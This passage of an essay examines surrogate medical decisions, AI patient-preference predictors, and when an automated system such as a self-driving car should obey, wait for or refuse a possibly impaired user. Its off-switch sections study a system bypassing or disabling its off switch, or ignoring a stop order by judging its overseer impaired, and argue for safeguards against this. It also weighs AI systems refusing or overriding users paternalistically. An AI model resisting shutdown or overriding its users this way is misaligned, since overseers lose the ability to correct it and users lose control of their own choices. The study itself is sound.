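Without a directive, substituted judgement depends on how well the surrogate can predict what the patient would have chosen. To test this, researchers describe hypothetical illnesses to people who have capacity, ask which treatments they would want, and separately ask their surrogates to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports on 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, in which the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had picked did no better than next of kin, and doctors did worse than either in several studies.

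Talking about treatment beforehand did not improve surrogates' accuracy overall, though the evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies that asked about dementia and similar conditions, found that surrogates had a median accuracy of 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%. In one of those studies, of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. Surrogates also tend not to know when they are wrong. In a Swiss survey, *I Wish I Knew*, over 80% of people felt that they knew their partner's wishes, but between 35% and 81% answered correctly, depending on the question.

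Some of the errors probably come from surrogates' own values. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 6,000 people read about an unconscious 85-year-old. Respondents who would want life-sustaining treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it. 21.5% endorsed it for a patient with dementia, compared with 39.8% for one without. Even when a directive asked for treatment, dementia made respondents 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it. The respondents were strangers judging short descriptions, but the last result suggests that people may override written wishes they find hard to identify with.

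*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* states that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. If chance means a coin flip, this is too harsh, because surrogates do better than that. But a coin flip is a weak baseline. In one American survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, so a stranger who always answered "no treatment" would be right in 75% of such cases.

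Shalowitz and colleagues tested a slightly more careful rule of this kind. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. In a set of cases that were easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. The rule did as well as the family without any information about the individual. But it is wrong about every patient with unusual wishes, and in the coma example all of its errors fall on the quarter of people who would want to live.

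### Preference predictors

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that it would use large surveys of people's backgrounds, attitudes and treatment choices to estimate what someone with the patient's characteristics would most likely want. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor, which would train a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records, interviews or other writing. They had not finished a detailed prototype by April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*.

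Another group built the first working predictor, although it did not use a language model trained on personal writing. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One version used only demographic data, one added information typical of medical records, and one included richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6% accuracy. This is good evidence that a computer can match a partner on one common question, but little evidence about unusual treatments or people who had never answered a survey.

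Tests of language models have given similar figures, but the patients were synthetic. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed GPT-4 a set of 28 treatment choices by each of 50 synthetic patients, modelled on real people with a history of cancer, and it predicted about 70% of their other choices. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), also by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested it on choices between donor kidneys by 605 synthetic patients. It was 75.5% accurate after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% accurate after five. Much of that accuracy probably came from things nearly everyone wants, such as a kidney that works for longer.

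The kidney patients were also simpler than real ones. A statistical model generated their answers using the Boltzmann formula, with different weights for each patient, so none of them was in denial, panicking or trying to please a daughter. Real people have been harder to imitate. In one non-medical experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), language models built to imitate particular people predicted less than 60% of their choices. GPT-4 is several generations old, so newer models may do better on all these tasks.

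Earp and colleagues cite a more encouraging result, in which models built from interviews predicted people's attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy. In that study, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), the models matched about 69% of people's survey answers, and people matched about 81% of their own answers two weeks later. The 85% is the first figure divided by the second. People's inconsistency limits every predictor. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review reporting that about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences in ways that are hard to foresee, so even a perfect record of last year's wishes would be wrong for some of them.

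Training a system to predict someone's preferences can change the preferences they state. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 9 of 15 people changed their stated care preferences while teaching an AI agent to speak for them. They may have thought harder about what they wanted, or the software may have led them. We can't tell which from the new answers alone.

A predictor could still help as a second opinion. Suppose that a surrogate is right 68% of the time and a predictor 70%, that their errors are independent, and that treatment and refusal are equally likely beforehand. They agree in 57% of cases, and when they do they are right 83% of the time. When they disagree, the predictor is right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Using both doesn't raise overall accuracy above 70%, but the family can see from the disagreements which decisions need more thought. In practice,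 surrogates and predictors both lean towards the majority's answer, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than in this example.

### Whose judgement a prediction is

Relying on even an accurate predictor may fail to respect the patient. Critics of Rid and Wendler's proposal argued that "most people like you refuse this" is not part of the patient's own thinking. A woman might want treatment for religious reasons that few people of her age and education share, and the survey would count against giving it to her. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped build the Swiss predictor, argued that respecting autonomy means applying the patient's own reasons, and that a correct guess reached another way is not enough.

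Earp and colleagues reply that a family can respect a grandfather's wish to refuse treatment without knowing his reasons. They also think a personalised predictor could supply reasons. For example, it might find an old email about a friend's father who couldn't speak after a stroke, in which the patient said he would never want to live like that. The family could then judge how much the email matters. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* uses this example to argue that if the patient's writing contains such remarks, a system only has to find them, and if it doesn't, there is little reason to think that a model trained to imitate the patient's prose has learned their medical wishes.

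The objection is much stronger against letting a predictor decide than against consulting one. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that others should decide the same way. Survey data can be evidence on the factual question, as can a doctor's experience of similar patients. Families also rely on generalisations, often without noticing. But a predicted 70% chance that the patient would refuse describes the evidence, and nobody should record it as the patient's refusal.

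In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a patient preference predictor, but many wanted to control how doctors used the result. The other five said they would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Some surrogates, then, are not trying to choose what the patient would have chosen, as substituted judgement requires. *Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that 18 years after such predictors were first proposed, no hospital was using one in patient care.

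### Support instead of substitution

Disability rights campaigners object to the whole practice of deciding for someone else. Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them the support they need to exercise it. Legal capacity means having rights and being able to act on them, for instance by signing a contract or refusing an operation. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the convention concluded that a state may never take away a person's legal capacity because they have poor decision-making skills. On this reading, the capacity tests in English law are discriminatory, and states must replace substituted decision-making with supported decision-making.

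Support can mean plain language, more time, pictures, or a trusted friend who knows what a particular gesture means, and the person can refuse it. If serious efforts fail to establish what the person wants, the committee requires a "best interpretation of will and preferences" in place of best interests. For the woman with pneumonia, that would take into account her directive and her remark to her daughter, but also her pleasure in music and whether she pulls away from a needle. Substituted judgement is based on what she would choose with her abilities restored, so it can easily overlook her present feelings and reactions, which a best interpretation has to include.

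The committee reasonably objects to capacity assessments, since assessors often disagree and mostly question people who refuse what doctors recommend. But its own proposal works poorly for people whose wishes are clear, such as a man in a manic episode who may say repeatedly that he wants to give away his house. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that banning involuntary treatment in such cases would damage other rights in the convention, including the rights to health and to life. The committee also says that a loss of mental capacity should not bring an advance directive into force, which would remove the usual trigger for a self-binding directive.

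George Szmukler, a psychiatrist sympathetic to the convention, proposed distinguishing "will" from "preferences". A person's will consists of their lasting values and commitments, while a preference is what they want at the moment. When the manic man's preference conflicts with his will, others may protect the will. Szmukler would apply this rule to everybody, with or without a psychiatric diagnosis, which answers part of the charge of discrimination. But somebody still has to judge which wishes belong to the man's will, and that brings back much of what the committee wanted to abolish.

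Unconscious people are a different kind of hard case because nobody can help them make decisions in the usual way. Peru ended guardianship for disabled adults in 2018 but kept an exception for people in a coma who had not already named a supporter. For an unconscious passenger in a car, "best interpretation" and "substituted judgement" would both lead to getting medical help.

### The informed, clear-headed self

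Substituted judgement relies on an imaginary version of the patient. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court considered the case of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state. The court imagined her becoming lucid for a moment, understanding her condition and deciding whether to stop treatment. Some philosophers use a more idealised self to define what is good for anyone, including people with full capacity.

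In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has the same makeup but knows all the relevant facts and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids. On Railton's account, a person's good is what this better-informed self would want the person to seek in their actual situation, even if the better-informed self might want something else for himself.

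Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a superintelligent machine should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, where those wishes agree. In his simplest example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B should give him box B.

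These examples are persuasive because the correction is small. Lonnie would thank anyone who explained about the milk. But full information would change most people far more. A passenger who had vividly experienced every kind of life open to them might lose interest in bars, friends and home, and recommend that their actual self join a monastery. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that someone who had absorbed all this would have a different personality, so it is unclear why the actual person should accept their advice. The order in which they learned things might also affect what they recommend, so there could be several idealised selves who give different advice.

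Railton has the idealised self advise the actual one, but this only partly solves the problem. David Sobel suggested in 1994 that a fully informed self might see ordinary life much as we see life after severe brain damage, and might think the actual person better off dead. Similarly, in Dworkin's case, an abler Margo judged in advance that a diminished life would not be worth prolonging, but the woman living that life was enjoying it.

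Yudkowsky recognised the problem and called part of it "distance", meaning how much explanation people would need before they accepted an extrapolated wish as their own. Box B is at a short distance and the monastery at a very long one. A cautious surrogate, or a car, could choose to make only corrections that the person would readily accept on hearing the facts. The drunk passenger who has forgotten a flight would accept a reminder. This limit works less well for the people who most need someone else to decide. A deluded passenger would reject even a simple correction, and a passenger with dementia might accept it and then forget it, so other people would have to judge which corrections were small enough to make on the passenger's behalf.

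## When to follow, wait or refuse

A family deciding about hospital treatment often has hours or days, while a self-driving car whose passenger gives a doubtful order at midnight has seconds and usually nobody to consult. The car can defer to the passenger's present order or act on its own estimate of what the passenger wants. The better choice depends on how likely the order and the estimate are to be wrong, and how serious the consequences of each error would be.

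### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a very simple version of this choice. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, $U$, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person, who does know $U$, can let the action go ahead or press an off switch. The robot's only aim is to get the best result for the person. Its gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

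$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the robot's beliefs about $U$. If the person always stops harmful actions and never stops good ones, $\Delta$ can't be negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad, because the veto removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones.

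For people who make mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann model. With $\beta$ defined so that higher means more reliable (they use the inverse), it gives

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta U)}$$

Waiting can be the wrong choice. In their example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and they think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car's task is clear, and a toddler could hardly recognise a fault in its driving, let alone respond sensibly to one.

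Suppose an action is worth either 10 or −10 and $\beta$ is 0.05. The person lets a good action go ahead 62% of the time and a bad one 38% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. If the car assigns a 90% probability to the action being good, waiting is worth $0.9 \times 0.62 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 0.38 \times 10$, or about 5.2.

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for the person |
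|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 2.2 |

The car should act if it is 90% confident in its plan and wait if it is 60% confident. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the car's estimate favours acting, waiting is better exactly when the person's chance of choosing correctly (62% here) is higher than the car's confidence in its plan. An uncertain system should therefore defer even to a very unreliable person.

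Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the game to people whose errors don't follow the Boltzmann formula. Someone with two options can only err by picking the worse one, so any kind of unreliability comes down to two probabilities: $c_+$, the chance that the person allows a good action, and $c_-$, the chance that they stop a bad one. If the action is good with probability $p$, gains $G$ when it is good and loses $L$ when it is bad, waiting beats acting when

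$$(1-p)\,c_-\,L \;>\; p\,(1-c_+)\,G$$

A person should be able to veto an action when the expected harm that correct vetoes prevent is greater than the expected benefit lost to mistaken ones. Suppose a drunk passenger shouts at a self-driving car to pull over. The car estimates a 90% chance that driving on is right, which would gain 10, and a 10% chance that the passenger is seriously ill, in which case driving on would lose 100. If the passenger has a 62% chance of objecting when driving on is wrong, and the same chance of not objecting when it is right, correct vetoes prevent an expected loss of 6.2 and mistaken ones lose an expected benefit of 3.4. The car should let the passenger stop it, even though it estimates that the passenger is probably wrong.

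This version also covers passengers whose behavior isn't described well by a low $\beta$. An unconscious passenger's elbow is equally likely to hit the button whether the plan is good or bad, so $c_+$ and $c_-$ add up to 1. Waiting is then never better than choosing the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this kind of accidental press to a lightning strike. If a delusion makes someone more likely to veto good plans than bad ones, the sum is below 1 and waiting is even worse.

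The threatened passenger is different because they know about the threat and the car has no information about it. If going home tonight would get them hurt, they are right to veto it.

Making a system less sure of everything makes it more willing to defer, but can also make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. Few people would want to ride in a car that asked them to approve every turn, even though it would be easy to correct.

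### Should a robot follow orders?

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared a robot that follows every order with one that infers what the person wants from their orders so far, then does what best satisfies those wants. They give two examples of why neither obedience nor disobedience is always right. A car should let its owner take over if it is driving too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child turn on manual driving by accident.

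"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot follows every order only if the person never makes a mistake. With anyone else it sometimes disobeys, and on average it does more good for the person than a robot that always obeys, which can do no better than the orders it receives. As it learns, it follows fewer orders, until it follows only the ones that are best. An erratic person eventually gains more from such a robot but has to wait longer, because each of their orders contains less information about what they want. A car taking orders from a very drunk stranger therefore has many errors to correct but little information about what the stranger wants.

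The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues used simulations to test what happens when that model is wrong. At each step, the simulated person ordered the robot to take one of ten actions. Each action had ten features with random values, and the person's wants were a random set of weights on those features. The person chose by the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 0.5$ on the scale used here. The robot's model had too few features or too many.

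When its model was missing features, the robot disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient than it would have been with the true model, but it still did better than the robot that simply followed orders.

A car may treat a passenger's request as a mistake if it lacks the feature that explains the request. Suppose one route is fast and cheap, one is middling on both counts, and one is slow and expensive. A passenger asks for the middling one because it runs along the sea. If the car scores routes only on speed and price, no combination of weights makes that route better than both of the others, so the car will treat the request as a mistake however often the passenger repeats it. If the car also had a feature for scenery, or even several irrelevant features that happened to vary between the routes, some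 combination of weights could explain the request.

Errors about $\beta$ don't change the actions of a robot that ignores prior beliefs and acts on whichever preferences best fit its orders, because changing $\beta$ only rescales all the weights together. The theoretically optimal robot is more sensitive to such errors because it balances the orders against its prior beliefs, and $\beta$ sets that balance, as it did for the passenger who asked three times for a bar.

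The best-fit robot also follows a person's first order if any possible set of wants would make that order the best one. Milli and colleagues turned this into a test for missing features. For a trial period of ten orders, the robot obeys and checks whether its model, given each order alone, would have led it to do the same thing. If the model often would not have, it probably lacks something the person cares about, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

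Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should eventually aim for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now robots should err towards obedience. That seems right for a car, but a test of ten sober rides could not reveal that the car's model leaves out nausea, because nausea hardly matters until the passenger is drunk. The simulated people also had fixed wants and reliability, so these results don't show how long a trial period should be for someone whose condition changes during the evening.

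### When the order is to stop

Obedience matters most when people are trying to correct the system itself. Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. A system that is allowed to disregard impaired people can avoid correction by deciding that its overseer is impaired.

"The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al.) proves that if a system is certain what a person wants, it should let the person decide whether to switch it off only if the person never makes mistakes. If the system expects any mistakes, it does better, by its own estimate, to bypass the switch. This holds even when the system is certain and wrong, which is when people most need the switch.

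Even a small doubt about whether the overseer is sober can lead a system to ignore an order to stop. Suppose a system is 99% sure that its plan is good, and that a bad plan would do as much harm as a good one would do good. A sober overseer stops 99% of bad plans and 1% of good ones. If the system knows that the overseer is sober, an order to stop makes the plan equally likely to be good or bad. But suppose the system allows a 1% chance that the overseer is impaired and presses stop half the time regardless of the plan. The system then treats the order as evidence of impairment, which becomes 20% likely, and the plan is still 60% likely to be good, so the system would carry on. Yet the overseer may have pressed stop because they noticed that the system's initial 99% confidence was mistaken.

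This is a good reason to treat shutdown orders differently from ordinary requests. A self-driving car could weigh a drunk passenger's request to go to a bar against other information, but obey any authorised order to stop, regardless of the person's apparent state. Suspected impairment could then justify doing less than someone asks, but never continuing after they have given an order to stop.

The toddler is an obvious counterexample if everyone in a car counts as an overseer. The solution is to decide beforehand who has the authority to stop the car. A parent or the company's remote staff could hold the switch, so that people rather than the car would have judged the child's competence. Stopping is also not always safe. Switching off has a value of zero in the game, but on a motorway its value could be far lower, so an order to stop should mean pulling over at the nearest safe place. No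 refinement of the rule prevents a companion from forcing the passenger to order a stop on an empty road.

Someone who prefers the approach of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reply that the system in the example fails because its 99% confidence is too high, and that a fixed rule ignores what the system knows, while the right amount of uncertainty would make it defer when it should. But the system can't be relied on to notice its own overconfidence, and Milli and colleagues' results show that a few missing features are enough to make it disobey too often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about $U$. If the system could learn what the person wants in another way, it might have reason to disable the switch, find out what it could, and then decide for itself.

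A different approach is to design the system to value being shut down and carrying on equally, so that the overseer's sobriety makes no difference to it. Nate Soares and colleagues tried to do this in 2015. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's group could get was a robot that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off, which gives it no positive reason to keep the switch working.

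A more practical safeguard is for the system to stop as ordered and report that it thinks the overseer is drunk. A second person could then decide whether to restart it. This takes time, and the second person may be wrong too, but a system with a bad plan would have to mislead two people, whereas otherwise it could ignore the order just by concluding that the overseer was drunk.

An obedient system still has to decide which order to follow when the same person has given conflicting ones at different times. Milli and colleagues assume that what a person wants never changes, so a hundred earlier orders can outweigh a new one. If a passenger had just moved house, the system would keep treating their new address as a mistake. Following only the latest order has the opposite problem. If a passenger said at six o'clock not to take them to the bar after midnight, a request to go there after midnight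 would override that instruction just when they had wanted it to apply.

One compromise is to let the passenger cancel an earlier instruction after a delay that they chose when giving it. A half-hour wait would outlast a passing impulse but not a real change of mind. An order to stop the car should take effect at once, because the passenger who gave the instruction at six could not have known what would be happening in the car at midnight.

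### Detecting impairment from outside

All of these rules work better if the car has evidence of impairment that does not come from the order itself. *In-Ride Alcohol-Impairment Detection in E-Scooterists with False-Alarm Control* (Capuccini and Pai, 2026) describes a detector that gathers such evidence from how someone rides. Capuccini and Pai both work for Voi, an e-scooter rental company.

The scooter's sensors record its acceleration, rotation and throttle position 100 times a second. Each second, the program measures how irregular these signals were over the previous ten seconds and compares the result with the same rider's other rides. It turns the difference into an impairment score and keeps a running average. If the average crosses a threshold, the program raises an alarm.

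The program finds the peak running average of each of 43 rides, all sober, and sets the threshold at the highest peak. If a new sober ride is like the others, its peak is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 44, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold and raises a false alarm is 1/44, or about 0.023. Because the threshold is based on the peak of each ride, this limit on false alarms holds for the whole ride, however often the program checks. A simpler detector that tested each ten-second window separately, at the same nominal setting, raised false alarms on 11% of sober rides.

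The test data covered 141 rides by 25 people: 45 sober, 50 at a target blood alcohol level of 0.05%, and 46 at 0.08%. With the limit at 0.023, the detector caught 91% of the rides at 0.08% and 50% of those at 0.05%, typically within half a minute. It raised a false alarm on one of the 45 sober rides, or about 2%, so the data can't confirm the limit very precisely.

Everyone rode indoors at up to 7 km/h. They rode sober first, then at the lower level, then at the higher one, so practice or tiredness may account for some of the difference the detector picked up. The method also needs a person at the controls. A passenger in a self-driving car isn't steering, so the car would have to rely on breath, speech, eye movements or something similar.

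Under a 2021 US law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) must require new cars to have systems that detect impairment without any action by the driver and then prevent or limit driving. The final rule was due in November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. In January 2026 the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to block funding for the requirement, according to Dallas Express' *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired*. In April, Roy's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* (2026) proposed repealing the requirement. By 24 October NHTSA had not yet formally proposed a rule, as Fix reported in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026).

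NHTSA says the technology isn't ready. Its report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), describes error rates around the legal limit as unacceptably high and finds no production car that can passively measure whether a driver is over that limit. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving disagrees, stating in its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) that suitable passive technology already exists. The two may partly be applying different standards, since a device can work well on most drivers and still make too many mistakes to be installed in every new car.

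Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA estimates that a system with 99.9% accuracy could still make millions to tens of millions of errors annually. That looks too low, because 0.1% of 227 billion is 227 million.

### How many alarms are right

False alarms are a serious problem because most people are sober. Suppose 2% of a taxi company's passengers are impaired, and a detector flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 passengers, it flags 18 of the 20 who are impaired and 49 of the 980 who are not. Only 18 of the 67 flagged passengers, about 27%, are impaired. Chatbot companies have the same problem when they try to detect users in crisis.

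| Setting | Impaired | Detected | False alarms | Flagged people who are impaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi passengers at all hours | 2% | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| The same, with the e-scooter detector's rates | 2% | 91% | 2.3% | 45% |
| Outside a bar at midnight | 30% | 90% | 5% | 89% |
| All US driving trips | 0.06% | 90% | 5% | 1% |

The 0.06% in the last row is an estimated 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020 divided by the 227 billion trips, both figures that NHTSA cites. The row for the bar shows how much the time and place matter. If the car ignored them, it would treat a passenger flagged at eight in the morning like one flagged at midnight, but using them would make it rate everyone who works late near a bar as more likely to be drunk.

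An alarm should also change the car's behaviour less than one might expect. In the earlier choice between outcomes worth 10 and −10, suppose that sober passengers almost always choose correctly and impaired ones do so 62% of the time. If 27% of flagged passengers are impaired, a flagged passenger still chooses correctly about 90% of the time. The car should override a flagged passenger only if it estimates that its own plan is more than 90% likely to be right, and it will seldom have enough evidence about where a stranger wants to go to justify that estimate.

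### Between obeying and refusing

In the first row of the table, refusing a flagged passenger's order would usually mean refusing a sober person. Capuccini and Pai argue that an alarm shows only an unusual pattern of riding, not drunkenness. They want responses to come in tiers, starting with a warning or a lower speed, with a person reviewing any response that would have serious consequences for the rider. They tested the alarm but none of the responses. NHTSA says the options depend on whether the car is already moving. Keeping a parked car parked is likely to work, but stopping a moving car in its lane could cause a crash.

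A self-driving car has more choices than that, because it can keep driving safely while it settles the question. The responses below are ordered from least to most intrusive.

| Response | Cost to a passenger whose order was sound | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again, mentioning a relevant fact | A few seconds | The passenger will forget the fact or can't speak freely |
| Delay | Some minutes | The order is urgent, or the condition will outlast the delay |
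| Choose the more reversible option | A detour or a postponement | Every option rules something out |
| Call a trusted person | Privacy, perhaps embarrassment | The trusted person is the one making the threats |

Asking "Are you sure?" is nearly useless, since whatever produced the order will probably produce a yes. "You have a flight at seven, do you still want to go to the bar?" is much better, because it could correct the mistake whether the passenger is drunk or just forgetful. The reply also gives the car more evidence about whether the passenger is impaired. If 70% of impaired passengers and 10% of sober ones give a confused answer, then among flagged passengers a confused answer would raise the probability of impairment from 27% to 72%, while a clear one would lower it to about 11%. After a clear answer, the car could follow the order.

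Waiting helps when a person is acting on an impulse that will fade. It helps little when someone is drunk, because alcohol takes hours to leave the blood, and it is the wrong response when someone is about to be sick.

Choosing the reversible option often has no downside at first. If the bar and the passenger's home are both across the river, the car can cross the bridge before it has to decide. After that, the options are rarely as neutral as they look. If the car takes the passenger home "for now", they could still go to the bar, but a tired person at their own front door will probably stay in. If it goes to the bar first, the passenger can still go home later, but may have had several more drinks by then.

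A trusted person can know things that no sensor detects, such as that the passenger's best friend is having a birthday party at that bar. The passenger should choose this person in advance, while sober. The car should still treat this person's answer as evidence, not as final, because relatives often misjudge what a patient wants. If the passenger doesn't respond at all, the car should skip these steps and get medical help.

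The car should move to a more intrusive response only if the milder one leaves real doubt and the possible harm is large enough to justify it. Whether it may refuse, even when it is probably right, is a moral question that these probabilities can't settle. Small obstacles can also add up to a refusal. A car that asks four times, waits twenty minutes and then phones the passenger's sister has refused to go to the bar. It should tell the passenger plainly that it is refusing, so they can find another way there.

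## Paternalism and its risks

A self-driving car that refuses to go to a bar because the passenger would be better off at home is acting paternalistically. In a widely used definition, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin describes paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, because one believes it will make them better off. Whether a refusal is paternalistic therefore depends on the reason for it. A taxi company that turns drunk people away to keep its seats clean is protecting its own property, and one that won't let them drive is mainly protecting other people on the road.

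Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that paternalism need not limit a person's liberty. In her view, it is insulting because the paternalist substitutes their own judgement for the person's about something that is the person's to decide. On her account, a car's refusal to take a passenger to a bar is paternalistic even if the passenger can still walk or take a taxi.

### The man at the bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge that an official knows is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the official should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

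Soft paternalism interferes only where a choice is not sufficiently voluntary, as when someone stops a man from crossing a bridge because he doesn't know it may collapse. Hard paternalism interferes even with a fully voluntary choice, and would stop the man even if he knew the danger and wanted to cross anyway. Mill accepted soft paternalism but rejected hard paternalism.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg called a choice fully voluntary if the person is competent, nobody is coercing or manipulating them, they aren't ignorant or mistaken about anything relevant, and no temporary state such as drunkenness, exhaustion or rage is distorting their judgement. The threatened passenger could easily pass the English capacity test but doesn't meet this standard. Most people don't meet it on most days either, so Feinberg asked only whether a choice is voluntary enough, and set a higher standard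 for choices that risk graver or less reversible harm.

The soft paternalist's argument then runs as follows:

1. A choice made in ignorance, under threat or in delirium is not fully the person's own.
2. Stopping such a choice does not override the person's will.
3. An onlooker often can't tell whether a dangerous choice is voluntary without stopping the person for a moment.
4. The onlooker may therefore interfere briefly to find out, and may go on interfering only if the choice proves not to be voluntary enough.

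The first premise fits the man at the bridge better than the drunk passenger, who knows what a bar is and has some reason to go there. The second premise is true only of stopping someone. Even if the passenger's request for the bar doesn't express their will, being driven home may not express it either, so a car that sets the request aside still needs a separate reason for its choice of destination.

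But the argument depends most on an assumption missing from the list, that an onlooker who has stopped someone can then tell whether the choice was voluntary. At the bridge, the onlooker can settle this by asking whether the person knew it was about to collapse. With dementia or depression, there may be no question that settles it, and doctors who watch the same interview can disagree about whether the patient has capacity.

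Interferers who can't see whether a choice is voluntary tend to judge by what the person chose. An example in Feinberg's earlier essay *Legal Paternalism* (1971) shows how easily this happens. A man asks a doctor for a drug, and the doctor replies that it will harm him. The man could answer in three ways:

- "No, it won't." He is mistaken about a fact, and the doctor may refuse on soft paternalist grounds.
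- "Good, I want to be harmed." Feinberg thinks this so odd that the doctor may presume the choice isn't voluntary until the man shows otherwise.
- "I know, but the pleasure is worth it." The choice may well be voluntary, so a doctor who refuses for the man's own good needs hard paternalism to justify it.

In the second case, the only evidence that the man's wish is involuntary is the wish itself. That is a fair reason to ask him more questions, since many people who say such things are ill. But if it counted as proof, anyone who wanted to interfere could classify any sufficiently strange wish as involuntary and practise hard paternalism while calling it soft.

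### The case for helping

Doing nothing can also fail people. *Dying with Their Rights On*, a 1973 paper by the psychiatrist Darold Treffert, described patients who came to harm after new legal protections stopped doctors from treating them against their will. Someone who is psychotic, freezing and convinced that the hospital is a trap gains little when an onlooker respects their freedom by not intervening.

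Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend a much gentler kind of help in *Nudge* (2008). They mainly argue that some influence is unavoidable. For example, a car's screen has to list one destination first, and passengers will pick that destination more often because it is first, so the designer may as well start with the one most passengers would want on reflection. This is a nudge only if people can easily choose something else.

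Defaults can have large effects. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new staff in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among similar staff who had to sign up. But many of the enrolled staff stayed at the low default contribution, including some who would probably have saved more if they had chosen for themselves. Other nudges have smaller effects. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) found that nudges raised the target behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points in published academic trials, but by only 1.4 in trials run by two large American nudge units.

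Colin Camerer and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a test for such policies that they called asymmetric paternalism. A policy passes if it does a lot for people who are making a mistake and costs everyone else very little. In its simplest form, the condition is

$$pB - (1-p)\,C > 0$$

where $p$ is the share of people making the mistake, $B$ is what the policy gains each of them and $C$ is what it costs each of the others. Suppose that 2% of passengers who ask for a bar late at night have forgotten something important, and that going home instead is worth 50 to each of them. If a reminder costs everyone else 0.1 and always works, the average gain is 1 − 0.098, or about 0.9. If a refusal costs everyone else 10, the average loss is 8.8. The reminder passes even though the car has no idea which passengers have forgotten something, so this kind of help largely avoids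 the weak point in the soft paternalist's argument.

### The case for restraint

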